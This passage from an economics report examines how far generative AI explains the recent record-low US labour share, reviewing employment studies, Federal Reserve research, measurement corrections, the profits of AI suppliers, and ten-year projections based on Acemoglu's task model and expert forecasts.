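Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged during the pandemic, before generative AI. Brookings lists other ways exposed occupations may differ, including over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work, exposure to tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers. Any of these could also explain recent employment patterns. Rising interest rates are another possible cause, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked. They also note that exposed occupations had returned to about their pre-pandemic relative position by November 2022, so the later fall is more than a correction of earlier over-hiring.

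*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses government data by industry to compare 22- to 24-year-olds with 35- to 44-year-olds. Employment of the younger group fell by about 16 per cent relative to the older group in exposed industries compared with other industries. To test whether this could be chance, the study reassigns exposure to industries at random. A gap this large is very rare when exposure is reassigned across all industries, but it appears about 12 per cent of the time when exposure is reassigned only within broad sectors. Something that affected whole sectors, such as a downturn in technology and finance, could therefore account for much of the gap. Reduced hiring explains only about a quarter of the gap, which does not fit well with the payroll data.

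The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. The American pattern is similar, although France has stronger employment protection. Because French firms cannot easily dismiss permanent staff, they would be expected to adjust by hiring fewer people, and their wage bills would then shrink only as older employees left. Headcount could also stay steady while firms moved from permanent to temporary contracts, which usually pay less. The French finding concerns hiring, so any conclusion about the labour share would require data on the firms' pay and value added.

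Evidence on pay in exposed occupations is also mixed. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports that earnings rose in highly exposed US occupations after ChatGPT's release, while unemployment did not change. Earnings can rise while the labour share falls, as the US industry data illustrate.

### Automating and augmenting uses

In the task model, AI lowers the labour share when it takes over tasks and hardly changes it when it helps people with tasks they keep. Two of the American studies separate these uses, including Makridis and Johnston, who count exposure as augmenting if AI needs a person to work with it and as automating if it can do the task alone. They find that employment rises by about 4 per cent with augmenting exposure, and wages also rise. With automating exposure, employment does not change significantly and total pay falls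 slightly.

A slight fall in total pay means that the labour share also fell, unless output fell by at least as much, which would be odd for a technology that firms choose to buy. This part of Makridis and Johnston's evidence most resembles displacement. The direction is harder to judge for augmenting uses, because both pay and output probably rose. Makridis and Johnston report the 10 per cent rise in output only for the two kinds of exposure together. If augmenting uses produced most of that rise, output grew much faster than pay even where AI was helping people, which the simple task model would not explain.

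Market power could lower the labour share by letting firms keep the gains from AI as profit. Makridis and Johnston's comparison of states is consistent with this, since workers who can leave are in a better position to claim part of the gains. Employment gains came almost entirely from states where workers changed jobs often before AI arrived. In states with low turnover, employment did not respond and wages rose by less.

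Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's classification of conversations with Claude to separate automation from augmentation. In a regression that included both, along with the overall level of use, one standard deviation more automation went with about 10 per cent lower employment among 22- to 25-year-olds. The effect shrank steadily with age. More augmentation went with about 2.4 per cent higher employment among workers aged 41 to 49. This age pattern is their best evidence that AI is responsible, since we would not expect higher interest rates or remote work to produce it.

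But the result depends on which AI platform's conversations the researchers use. When Yin and Ogut changed only the platform behind the exposure score in their own analysis, the estimated effect on employment changed by a factor of 1.9. The labels also go out of date quickly, as people move from chatbots to AI agents that work with little guidance. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) reports that a measure of firms' exposure to agents helps predict growth in their job advertisements six and nine months ahead, while older exposure scores add nothing significant once that measure is included.

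The clearest cases of automation may not appear in payroll data. Wang and colleagues review several studies of online freelance marketplaces, which generally find that generative AI reduced demand or earnings in writing and translation. Suppose a publisher used to pay a freelance translator 1,000 dollars for a job and now does it with software for 50. The translator loses that income, almost all of which was labour income. The publisher's value added rises by 950 dollars, which goes to profit unless the publisher raises pay or cuts prices. The national labour share falls, even though the publisher's employees keep their jobs and earn the same as before.

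## The record-low US labour share and how much of it AI explains

Losses like the translator's would show up only in national figures, and the US figures have drawn the most attention. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), workers received 52.7 per cent of the income of the US nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Most of the fall happened long before the current AI boom, although reporters such as Scheid (2026) have partly blamed AI for the record low.

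### When the share fell

| Period | Labour share, US nonfarm business |
|---|---|
| 1980s, average | 62.4% |
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| 2013 | about 56% |
| 2020 | about 58% |
| 2024, average | about 54.7% |
| First quarter of 2025 | about 55.3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% |

The 1980s average comes from Scheid, the figure for 2000 from Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026), and those for 2013 and 2020 from a short article by Grossman and Oberfield. The figures for 2024 and early 2025 are derived from indexes in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' September release, since the labour share moves in step with the ratio of unit labour costs to output prices.

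The US labour share has fallen 11 points since 2000, and about 8 of those points were lost by 2013, nearly ten years before ChatGPT's release. The share then recovered a little before falling again after the pandemic. It was level throughout 2024, when many office workers already used chatbots, and the latest fall began in 2025. Even if AI caused all of the 2-point fall since 2024, it would explain less than a fifth of the decline since 2000.

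The recent record lows are also uncertain, because revisions to the figures are nearly as large as the movements in them. In January, Rogelberg (2026) reported a record low of 53.8 per cent for the third quarter of 2025. In May, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reported 54.1 per cent for the first quarter of 2026, which was a new record low only because statisticians had since revised the earlier figure upwards. They later revised the 54.1 per cent down to 53.7.

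The September data imply that the share fell by 3.4 per cent, or nearly 2 points, in the year to the second quarter of 2026. In November, FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a series in the St. Louis Fed's public database, showed a fall of 1.8 per cent, or about 1 point, over the same period. The third-quarter figure of 52.7 comes from the newer data, so comparing it with the older second-quarter figure of 52.8 probably understates the fall between the two quarters. Unit labour costs dropped at an annual rate of 2.0 per cent in the third quarter, which would lower the share by about 0.3 of a point even if prices had not changed.

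Prices explain more of the second-quarter drop than technology does. At annual rates, hourly pay rose 2.6 per cent and output per hour 1.4 per cent, so unit labour costs rose 1.2 per cent. But the price of output rose 7.4 per cent, so the labour share fell by about 0.8 percentage points over the quarter. If prices had risen at an annual rate of 2 per cent, with the same growth in pay and productivity, the share would have fallen by about 0.1 points.

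Roytburg (2026), in *'I don't think there's a floor'*, attributes that inflation to oil. The extra revenue from higher oil prices goes first to the owners of oil wells, and many other firms raise their prices before they raise pay. AI that replaced workers would normally cause unusually fast productivity growth instead. Output per hour has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is faster than the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the 2.2 per cent average since 1947.

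### Two studies from the Federal Reserve banks

Two regional banks of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, published studies of the post-pandemic fall in 2026. Neither isolates AI.

In the New York Fed's *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), Richard Audoly and colleagues compared the labour share since 2019 with its path in earlier business cycles. Before 2000, the share usually rose in a recession, fell during the recovery and rose again late in the expansion. After the 2001 recession and the 2008 financial crisis, it fell more steeply and never properly recovered. Its path after the pandemic looked more like the pre-2000 pattern. It rose sharply, declined modestly and then stayed flat, 1.6 points below its pre-pandemic level. They write that, judging by past cycles, it would take a longer expansion for the share to rise again.

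Their chart of the labour share ends in 2025, and the share has fallen further since. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, Jared Bernstein finds it unusual that the share is falling while unemployment is low, because low unemployment used to help workers push up their pay. AI could be part of the reason, since it may have prevented the share from recovering. The price surge of 2026 could also have contributed, and the New York Fed's comparison cannot separate the two effects.

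Audoly and colleagues also tested whether the labour share fell because the economy had shifted towards industries that pay a smaller share of income to workers. They separated such shifts from changes within 14 sectors for 1999–2004, 2007–2012 and 2019–2024, counting wages and salaries but not benefits. In all three periods, almost all of the fall came from within the sectors.

That rules out one benign explanation, but it does not point to AI in particular. Automation lowers the labour share within sectors, but so do weaker unions, higher profit margins and the growth of each sector's least labour-intensive firms. The periods also end in 2024, before the most recent fall.

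The Boston Fed's *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026), by Vaishali Garga and Giovanni Olivei, uses narrower industry categories, which separate chemicals from machinery, for instance. It tracks the distribution of labour shares across these industries from 2019 to 2025 and finds that the decline was widespread. It then assesses two possible causes, technological change and firms' market power, meaning their ability to charge more than their costs. It finds that technology plays some role across industries, while the evidence for a separate rise in market power is more limited.

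Garga and Olivei's finding that technological change played "some role" doesn't quantify that role or separate out AI. They also leave open whether technology itself gave some firms more market power. Horwich (2026), in *Welfare gains from technology substantially reduced by tech-driven rise in market power*, describes Minneapolis Fed research that finds this happened after 1980. New technology raised the profit margins of leading firms, and its cost made it harder for new firms to enter. If the same is happening now, the Boston study's two causes, technology and market power, overlap.

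The breadth of the decline counts somewhat against AI as the main cause. Exposure to generative AI differs widely between, say, software and construction, so an AI-driven fall would probably be concentrated in the most exposed industries. A cause that affects every industry at once, such as prices rising faster than pay, fits a widespread decline better.

### Customs duties, owners' pay and shares in the company

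The official series divides workers' pay by everything customers pay for the sector's output, including taxes on production and imports. Joel Prakken, in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), objects that neither workers nor owners receive that tax money, and notes that US customs duties have recently surged.

Suppose a shop imports shoes for 50 dollars and sells them for 90. Its value added is 40 dollars, of which 25 goes to staff, so the labour share is 62.5 per cent. The government then charges a duty of 10 dollars, and the shop raises its price to 100. The staff still get 25 dollars and the owner still gets 15, but value added is now 50 dollars because it includes the duty, and the measured labour share falls to 50 per cent.

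Prakken excludes these taxes and finds that the share fell from 69 to 61 per cent between 2000 and 2022 and has not declined since ChatGPT's release. He still expects AI agents to lower the share, and allows that the fall may be hidden in a few industries, come later or appear when the data change.

The correction is right in principle and large enough to matter, since new duties worth 1 per cent of the whole sector's output lower a labour share of 55 per cent by about half a point. But duties are unlikely to explain all of the newest fall. To lower the share from 54.7 to 52.8 per cent on their own, they would have had to add 3.6 per cent to the sector's output, or about 2.7 per cent of GDP. Imported goods are worth roughly a ninth of GDP, so the average duty would have had to rise by some 25 percentage points, which is implausible. Prakken's data also stop in the first quarter of 2026, just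 before prices rose so much faster than pay.

Garga and Olivei write that the post-pandemic decline holds up under different definitions of the labour share, which seems to contradict Prakken. They can both be right because Garga and Olivei measure from 2019 and Prakken from November 2022. If both are right, most of the post-pandemic fall happened before ChatGPT was released.

A different problem with measuring the long decline is that changes in US tax law have led business owners to relabel pay as profit. Two doctors whose practice earns $1 million after other expenses might pay themselves $400,000 in salaries and take $600,000 as profit, although the practice would earn little without their work. The tax authority expects owners to pay themselves a "reasonable wage", but Platypus Economics' *No, the K-shaped economy isn't over* points out that this is a loose standard. The tax changes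 have also drawn labour-intensive firms out of the corporate sector into other legal forms.

Smith, Yagan, Zidar and Eric Zwick estimated how much these changes distort the corporate labour share, which fell from 62.9 to 57.9 per cent after about 1980. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of their work, this decline is overstated by 32 per cent, so the actual fall is about 3.4 points. The rest is mostly income of professionals in finance, health care and business services.

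The official nonfarm series has a similar problem, because it assumes that the self-employed earn employees' average hourly pay. It therefore treats a law firm partner as earning an ordinary wage and counts the rest of the partner's income as capital income. But the correction covers the decades up to 2017, and it could explain the fall since 2025 only if owners had relabelled a great deal of income in the past two years. econjared accepts the correction, regards the remaining two-thirds of the decline as real, and adds that the relabelled income goes mostly to people at the top.

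Pay in company shares raises a similar difficulty. Marginal Revolution's *Capital Gains Can Be Labor Income* (2026) quotes research on US manufacturing in which such pay made up 36 per cent of recipients' compensation between 2010 and 2019. Adding it to wages removes 32 per cent of the decline in manufacturing's labour share since the 1980s. This figure matches the 32 per cent for owners of private firms by coincidence, and the two should not be added together, because this one covers employees of manufacturers. Pay in shares could matter more during an AI boom, because technology companies use it heavily and their share prices have risen.

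A simpler measure shows a large fall whichever corrections one accepts. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits fell from 58 per cent of US gross domestic income in 1980 to 51.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Corporate profits rose from 7.2 to 11.7 per cent, a gain equal to about two-thirds of the fall in employees' share. Relabelled salaries account for some of this 4.5-point rise in profits, but not all of it.

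### More explanations than there is decline

Economists had several explanations for the falling labour share before generative AI existed, including globalisation. Firms in rich countries moved work to China and elsewhere, and labour shares fell more in the US industries whose imports grew most. The timing fits, since both the import surge and the steep part of the decline came after 2000. Grossman and Oberfield also cite work that traces the US decline to industries that use a lot of raw materials, which became more expensive as China grew. That mechanism would be worth testing again with data from 2026, when energy prices jumped.

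Market power is another possible explanation for the low labour share. Jan De Loecker and colleagues estimate that US firms' prices have risen well above their costs, which leaves more for profit. Grossman and Oberfield point out that such estimates usually assume new technology helps labour and capital equally. A firm that automates and needs fewer workers per dollar of sales can then look like one that has raised its prices. The evidence that employers face less competition for workers is weaker still, because several studies find that hiring in local labour markets has become less concentrated.

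In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, a research group close to the labour movement, argue that policy decisions slowed most workers' pay growth by weakening their bargaining power. They point to the decline of unions and a federal minimum wage that has lost much of its value. They think technology has little to do with the slow growth and that talk of AI distracts from the real problem.

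Some evidence supports them. Across US states since 1929, the labour share has been higher where and when more workers belonged to unions. Recent policy has also moved in the direction they warn about. Popular Information reports that the federal board that oversees union elections could not issue decisions for nearly a year after President Trump dismissed one of its members. The board oversaw 1,498 union elections in 2025, 30 per cent fewer than the year before. The administration has also proposed making it easier for employers to treat workers as independent contractors, who have no right to a minimum wage or to form a union.

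The timing is harder for the institute to explain, because union membership fell quickly in the 1980s and 1990s, when the labour share hardly moved. This may be partly because Bivens and Zipperer want to explain typical workers' pay rather than the labour share. If executives' salaries rise while everyone else's stand still, the typical worker's relative pay drops but the labour share does not. The institute's explanation also conflicts with estimates by Bergholt and colleagues that changes in bargaining power and labour supply slightly raised the US share from 2001 to 2022, while labour-saving technology lowered it. But the institute is right that bargaining power affects how much workers gain from a technology, and it also affects how quickly their pay catches up with prices.

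Grossman and Oberfield added up the declines in the labour share that published studies claim to explain, and the total was three or four times the actual fall. One study attributes 59 per cent of the US decline since 1980 to the ageing of the workforce, the relabelling of owners' pay accounts for 32 per cent of the corporate decline, and Bergholt and colleagues attribute at least half to automation. These estimates cover different years and measures, but together they exceed 100 per cent before counting globalisation, unions or market power.

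The main reason, they think, is that many studies describe different effects of the same event. When computers became cheap, firms replaced some workers with them. The biggest firms gained the most and took a larger share of the market. Cheap communication also made it easier to move work abroad, and the threat of moving it weakened unions. If four researchers each measured one of these causes, each would be partly counting the same fall. Researchers may also look harder for forces that lower the share than for forces that raise it, because journal editors want explanations of the fall.

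Estimates for other causes already account for all of the recent fall in the labour share. If a study now estimated that AI explains a third of it, the combined estimates would exceed the fall itself.

Grossman and Oberfield believed in 2022 that slow-moving forces, such as people acquiring scarcer skills, would stabilise the share, and they were encouraged by its recovery to about 58 per cent in 2020. It has since fallen another 5 percentage points. They expected these forces to take a long time, so the fall does not refute them, but it is a reason not to count on a rebound.

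### The profits of AI suppliers

AI can lower the labour share even if no one loses a job or takes a pay cut, because the companies that supply it pay little of their income to workers. Suppose the business sector produces 100 dollars and workers receive 54.70. A new AI industry adds 2 dollars of output and pays its staff 40 cents. The other 1.60 covers its chips, buildings and profit. Workers now receive 55.10 of 102 dollars, or 54.0 per cent, so the labour share has fallen by 0.7 of a percentage point.

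There seems to be no published estimate of the size of this effect, but a rough upper bound is possible. If staff receive a fifth of AI suppliers' income, as in the example, the suppliers alone would have had to add about 5.8 per cent to the sector's output to lower the share from 54.7 to 52.8 per cent. That is some 1.4 trillion dollars a year, three times what the United States was spending on net imports of large computers in the summer of 2026. AI suppliers are very unlikely to have grown by that much in two years, so this channel can explain only part of the fall.

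The effect of AI spending on the labour share also depends on who the customers are. If households buy AI subscriptions instead of restaurant meals, spending moves from a business that pays out a lot in wages to one that pays out little. If a firm pays for AI out of its existing profit, the money moves from one set of owners to another, and the national share does not fall. An AI developer that loses money can raise the share for a while. For example, a developer that earns $10 from customers and spends $12 on rented computing has a value added of minus $2, before counting any research that statisticians treat as investment, but it still pays salaries.

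Building data centres has a delayed effect on the labour share. According to figures compiled by the economist Joseph Politano and cited by Roytburg, US net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, rose from about 50 billion dollars a year through 2023 to an annual rate of 450 billion. An imported server adds the same amount to investment and to imports, which are subtracted from GDP, so buying it changes neither GDP nor the labour share. Meanwhile, the wages of construction workers on the site tend to hold the share up.

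Servers affect the labour share once they are running. If they last five years and customers pay enough for AI to cover the servers' cost, a year's purchases at that rate add 90 billion dollars a year to value added as depreciation, none of which goes to workers. The nonfarm business sector produces about 24 trillion dollars, so the labour share falls by about 0.2 percentage points. If firms bought servers at the same rate for five years, the fall would reach about 1 point. Any profit beyond the servers' cost would make it larger. The depreciation would not lower labour's share of net value added, which excludes depreciation.

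Audoly and colleagues found almost no shift of output towards sectors with low labour shares, which they might have seen if the growth of AI suppliers had already been important by 2024. But their 14 sectors are broad enough to hide some of the shift, since output that moves from a labour-intensive software firm to an AI company stays within the same sector. Much of the spending on servers also came after 2024.

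Overall profits have risen. For nonfinancial corporations, profit per unit of output was 18.7 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, while labour cost per unit fell 0.8 per cent. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the record margins largely predate the AI boom. Roytburg attributes those gains to a decade of ordinary automation, restraint in hiring and capital spending. But Daco expects AI to concentrate gains in a few large firms at first, as railways and the internet did, and sees no reason why the labour share should stop falling at 50 per cent.

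### Europe's partial recovery

The ILO estimates that by 2024 the labour share in Europe and Central Asia had regained almost half of what it lost between 2019 and 2022. The US share was flat in 2024 and then fell again. Access to AI does not explain the difference, because European firms could buy the same chatbots and Danish workplaces were using them widely by then.

Pay bargaining probably explains some of it. Collective agreements, which few American workers have, often run for a year or more, so European pay lagged behind when prices jumped in 2022 and caught up as unions negotiated new agreements. If so, a fall caused by inflation can reverse, as Europe's did, and the American fall of 2026 may partly reverse too if pay catches up with oil prices.

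The US also differs from Europe in that most large AI suppliers are American, so much of the profit on AI services sold to European firms may count as American income and lower the US labour share. Some of the US fall would then be unrelated to how American employers treat their workers.

The comparison has limits, because the ILO and US series cover different parts of the economy and the ILO's newer estimates show some recovery in Northern America as well. Those estimates also do not yet cover the quarters of 2026 in which the US share fell most. European figures for 2026 would help identify the cause, because Europe also had to pay more for oil. If Europe's labour share fell as much as America's, inflation would be the likelier cause. If it held steady, the cause would have to be more specific to the US, and AI suppliers' profits would be a stronger candidate.

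## How far the ten-year projections can be trusted

The data since 2022 do not yet separate AI's effect on the labour share from the effects of prices, tariffs and profits, so estimates for the next ten years still rely on projections. Acemoglu's projection, the best documented, gives a fall of 0.31 percentage points in the United States. Its inputs imply a fall of about 2.3 points if AI takes over all of the affected work instead of mostly helping people with it.

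### Changing the inputs

In the basic task model with plentiful capital, the size of the fall follows from a short formula:

fall in labour share = pay for exposed tasks, as a share of income × part of those tasks that AI takes over × (1 − cost saving)^(1 − σ)

In Acemoglu's projection, exposed tasks earn 20 per cent of pay, and pay is 57 per cent of income, so these tasks earn 11.4 per cent of income. If AI takes over 23 per cent of them and cuts the cost of each by 27 per cent, and if σ is 0.5, labour's share of income falls by 11.4 × 0.23 × √0.73, or 2.2 percentage points (2.3 with unrounded inputs). The next table varies the two inputs that economists dispute most. Its figures are this report's own calculations from Acemoglu's formula, and they assume that no new work appears.

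| Part of exposed tasks AI takes over in ten years | AI saves 10% | AI saves 27% | AI saves 40% | AI saves 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | −0.3 points | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| 10% | −1.1 | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| 23% | −2.5 | −2.2 | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| 50% | −5.4 | −4.9 | −4.4 | −2.5 |
| 100% | −10.8 | −9.7 | −8.8 | −5.1 |

The top row contains Acemoglu's published figure of 0.31. The share of tasks that AI takes over affects the fall in the labour share far more than the saving does. Going from 3 to 50 per cent of tasks multiplies the fall by about 17, whereas raising the saving from 10 to 80 per cent roughly halves it. With σ below 1, a larger saving makes the fall smaller, but it raises growth. If AI takes over 23 per cent of exposed tasks, raising the saving from 27 to 80 per cent trebles Acemoglu's productivity gain, from 0.66 to about 2 per cent.

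Published projections differ on all of these inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the numbers behind three of them. In one, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula in 2024 and got a productivity gain ten times as large as his. Another comes from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute with three scenarios up to 2030. None of the three sets of inputs gives the labour share directly, so the last column is again this report's own calculation, using the formula above with σ at 0.5 and full takeover.

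| Inputs | Exposed tasks | Part given to AI | Cost saving | Published productivity gain | Implied fall in labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% in 10 years | 2.2 points |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 0.7% in 6 years | 2.1 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 3.1% in 6 years | 5.7 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% in 10 years | 13.2 |
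| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 13.4% in 6 years | 12.1 |

In the extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues report that the labour share falls from 60 to 45 per cent by 2030. This 15-point fall is between the 12 points in the table and the 18 points the formula gives when σ is 1, so the simple calculation is a fair guide to the fuller model. Korinek and colleagues offer the scenarios as illustrations and do not say how likely each is.

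Aghion and Bunel's inputs imply that the labour share would fall by 13 points in a decade, more than in the extreme scenario, with half the productivity gain. That would exceed the whole US decline since 2000. I would not read it as their forecast, since they projected productivity, and much of the affected work may stay with people who use AI to do it faster. If AI took over a seventh of the affected work, as Acemoglu's 0.31 implies, the fall would be about 1.9 points.

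### Old ratings and falling prices

Acemoglu's exposure figure depends on ratings of what GPT-4 could do in 2023. Using those ratings for a ten-year projection assumes that AI will not become able to do any new kinds of task before the mid-2030s. Models have already improved a great deal, so this assumption makes the projected labour share too high. If exposed tasks accounted for 50 per cent of pay instead of 20, and nothing else changed, the 2.2-point fall would become 5.6 points.

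The estimate that firms find 23 per cent of exposed tasks worth automating is probably also too low, because AI has become much cheaper to run. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The rate varies with the test and the level of performance. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. The estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold a year on one mathematics competition to a thousandfold.

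Suppose a clerk's half-hour task costs a firm 15 dollars. AI could do it with 20 dollars' worth of computing, but a colleague would need 6 dollars' worth of time to check the result, so the firm leaves the task with the clerk. A year later, if computing prices fall at Epoch AI's average rate, the computing costs 1.54 dollars and the firm saves 7.46 dollars by switching. Further price falls add little, because even with free computing the firm would still pay for the checking and save only 9 dollars. So falling prices quickly make tasks worth automating, and then the cost of people's time limits further savings.

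Cheap models also limit what AI suppliers can charge. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the leading ones. A supplier would find it hard to keep a large profit margin on abilities that customers can soon run on their own computers, and this limit on prices helps wages more than the labour share.

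Slow adoption causes an error in the opposite direction, making the projected labour share too low. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board paper based mostly on evidence up to June 2026, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They find small effects on jobs and productivity so far. If large firms take ten years to reorganise their work, AI will do less by 2034 than even a good estimate of what it can profitably do. I think the old ratings and falling prices cause the larger error over ten years, though slow adoption may well cause the larger one over two or three years.

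### From saved time to output

Acemoglu's 27 per cent labour saving comes from short experiments with early AI tools, and the saving per task has probably grown since. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* found that each year of progress in the leading models was associated with an 8 per cent reduction in the time people took in its experiments. If that continued for ten years from Acemoglu's starting point, the saving would reach 68 per cent. Provided that AI took over the same tasks, productivity would then rise by 1.7 per cent instead of 0.66, and the labour share would fall by 1.5 percentage points instead of 2.2.

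Time saved on one step does not turn into an equal amount of finished output. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang measured this for programmers, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, test it and find customers, and those steps probably limit output once coding is faster.

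This would lower the growth projections a good deal. If firms turned only a sixth of each time saving into output (30 ÷ 180, a pessimistic reading, since 180 is the top of the range), Acemoglu's 27 per cent saving would shrink to 4.5 per cent, and productivity would rise by 0.1 per cent over the decade. The effect on the labour share depends on how firms react. If they still handed the same tasks to AI, the fall would be slightly larger than before, at 2.6 points. More likely, they would notice that the tool gains them little and hand over fewer tasks, and the fall would shrink in proportion.

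A company that produces more software may not earn more if customers do not use more of it. If it earns no more and does not cut staff, its labour share rises, as it does with any spending on AI that has not yet paid off. Counts of code or documents are therefore very weak evidence about the labour share until the extra output affects sales or payrolls.

### New work, scarce capital and large changes

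Acemoglu's projection leaves out new tasks, so its projected labour share is too low. By Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates, new tasks offset about half of displacement in the United States after 1987 and nearly all of it in the forty years before. An offset of half would cut the projected 2.2-point fall to about 1.1 points, and the earlier rate would nearly eliminate it. Neither rate is safe to assume, because AI may be able to do many of the new tasks too.

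The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects to a different omission. It argues that AI could speed up research, and that making research and development more capital-intensive could double productivity growth. That is a fair criticism of a paper about AI's whole effect on the economy, but such a shift would at first lower the labour share. The United States spends about 3.5 per cent of GDP on research and development. If a third of that moved from researchers' pay to computing, the labour share would fall by about 1.2 percentage points before the research produced any discoveries. Discoveries might later create work for people, but nobody can say how much.

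σ matters more when AI saves more of the cost of a task. With a saving of 27 per cent, the projected fall in the labour share is 2.2 points if σ is 0.5, 2.6 if it is 1 and 3.1 if it is 1.5, a range of less than one point. With a saving of 80 per cent, the same three values give falls of 1.2, 2.6 and 5.9 points, so a reliable projection needs a much better estimate of σ.

All of these figures also assume that firms can get as much capital as they want at the old price. If the capital stock did not grow at all, the 2.2-point fall would become about 4.8 points with σ at 0.5, because capital would be scarce and its owners could charge more for it. Conditions over the next few years will lie between these two cases. Carollo and colleagues document a sharp rise in data-centre investment, which eases the scarcity, but also rising prices for memory chips and other data-centre inputs. The fall could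 therefore be larger in the first years than after a decade, when supply has caught up.

Hulten's theorem holds only for small changes, but this limitation is less serious than it sounds. With Aghion and Bunel's inputs, the theorem gives a productivity gain of 6.8 per cent, and the full task model with σ at 0.5 gives about 8. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, multiplying the four inputs gives 14.4 per cent, and their full model gives 13.4. These errors are small next to the tenfold disagreement over the inputs, and the labour-share formula does not use the theorem.

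The assumption that displaced workers find other tasks is less reliable when the changes are large. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030 and earns no wages. A projection built for changes affecting 4.6 per cent of pay cannot represent that unemployment.

### The record of past forecasts

The best-known forecast of automation shows the risk of reading exposure as a prediction of job losses. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. US payroll employment rose from about 136 million that year to more than 155 million in 2025. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn assessed what individual workers do instead of whole occupations, and estimated that 9 per cent of US jobs were at high risk. However, Frey and Osborne were estimating what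 machines could technically do, and said they were not predicting how many jobs would disappear.

The labour share fell over the same years, from about 56 per cent in 2013 to 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. The 47 per cent estimate looks like a false alarm when tested against employment, but employment is a poor measure of changes in the division of income.

Forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too low. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that AI would reach 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics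 problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 per cent by September.

A year earlier, the forecasts had looked fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey answers with results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. On simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60 per cent and AI reached 72.6. On a test of hacking skills, their forecast was 20 points too low. The surveys differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that forecasters who did well in 2025 could still underestimate the faster progress in 2026.

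For the labour share, this record is evidence against the low exposure figures, but it is much weaker evidence about adoption or output. Carollo and colleagues conclude that the recent pickup in US productivity probably comes from causes older than generative AI, so economists who expected small early effects have been right so far, even though many of them underestimated the technology. Nobody can yet check the ten-year economic projections against results. Acemoglu's comes to 0.07 per cent a year, which is too small to detect in the data, and the larger ones put most of their gains in future years.

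### What experts expect for the labour share

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast the labour share itself (*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026). They used the official series for the US nonfarm business sector, which stood at 55.5 per cent in their 2025 baseline. Respondents gave an overall forecast and separate forecasts for three speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow case, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid case, it outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks.

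The table shows the median answer, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets. About 60 economists and 45 AI experts answered.

| Labour share, per cent | Economists, 2030 | AI experts, 2030 | Economists, 2050 | AI experts, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All things considered | 54.3 (53.5–55.0) | 54.0 (53.0–55.0) | 50.0 (48.6–52.2) | 49.6 (46.6–53.1) |
| Slow AI progress | 55.0 (54.5–55.3) | 54.9 (53.4–55.1) | 52.0 (50.0–54.4) | 52.0 (49.5–54.6) |
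| Moderate | 54.0 (53.0–55.0) | 53.0 (51.2–54.9) | 50.0 (46.4–52.0) | 47.4 (40.0–51.1) |
| Rapid | 52.0 (50.0–54.0) | 50.0 (45.4–52.6) | 45.0 (40.0–48.5) | 40.0 (30.0–48.0) |

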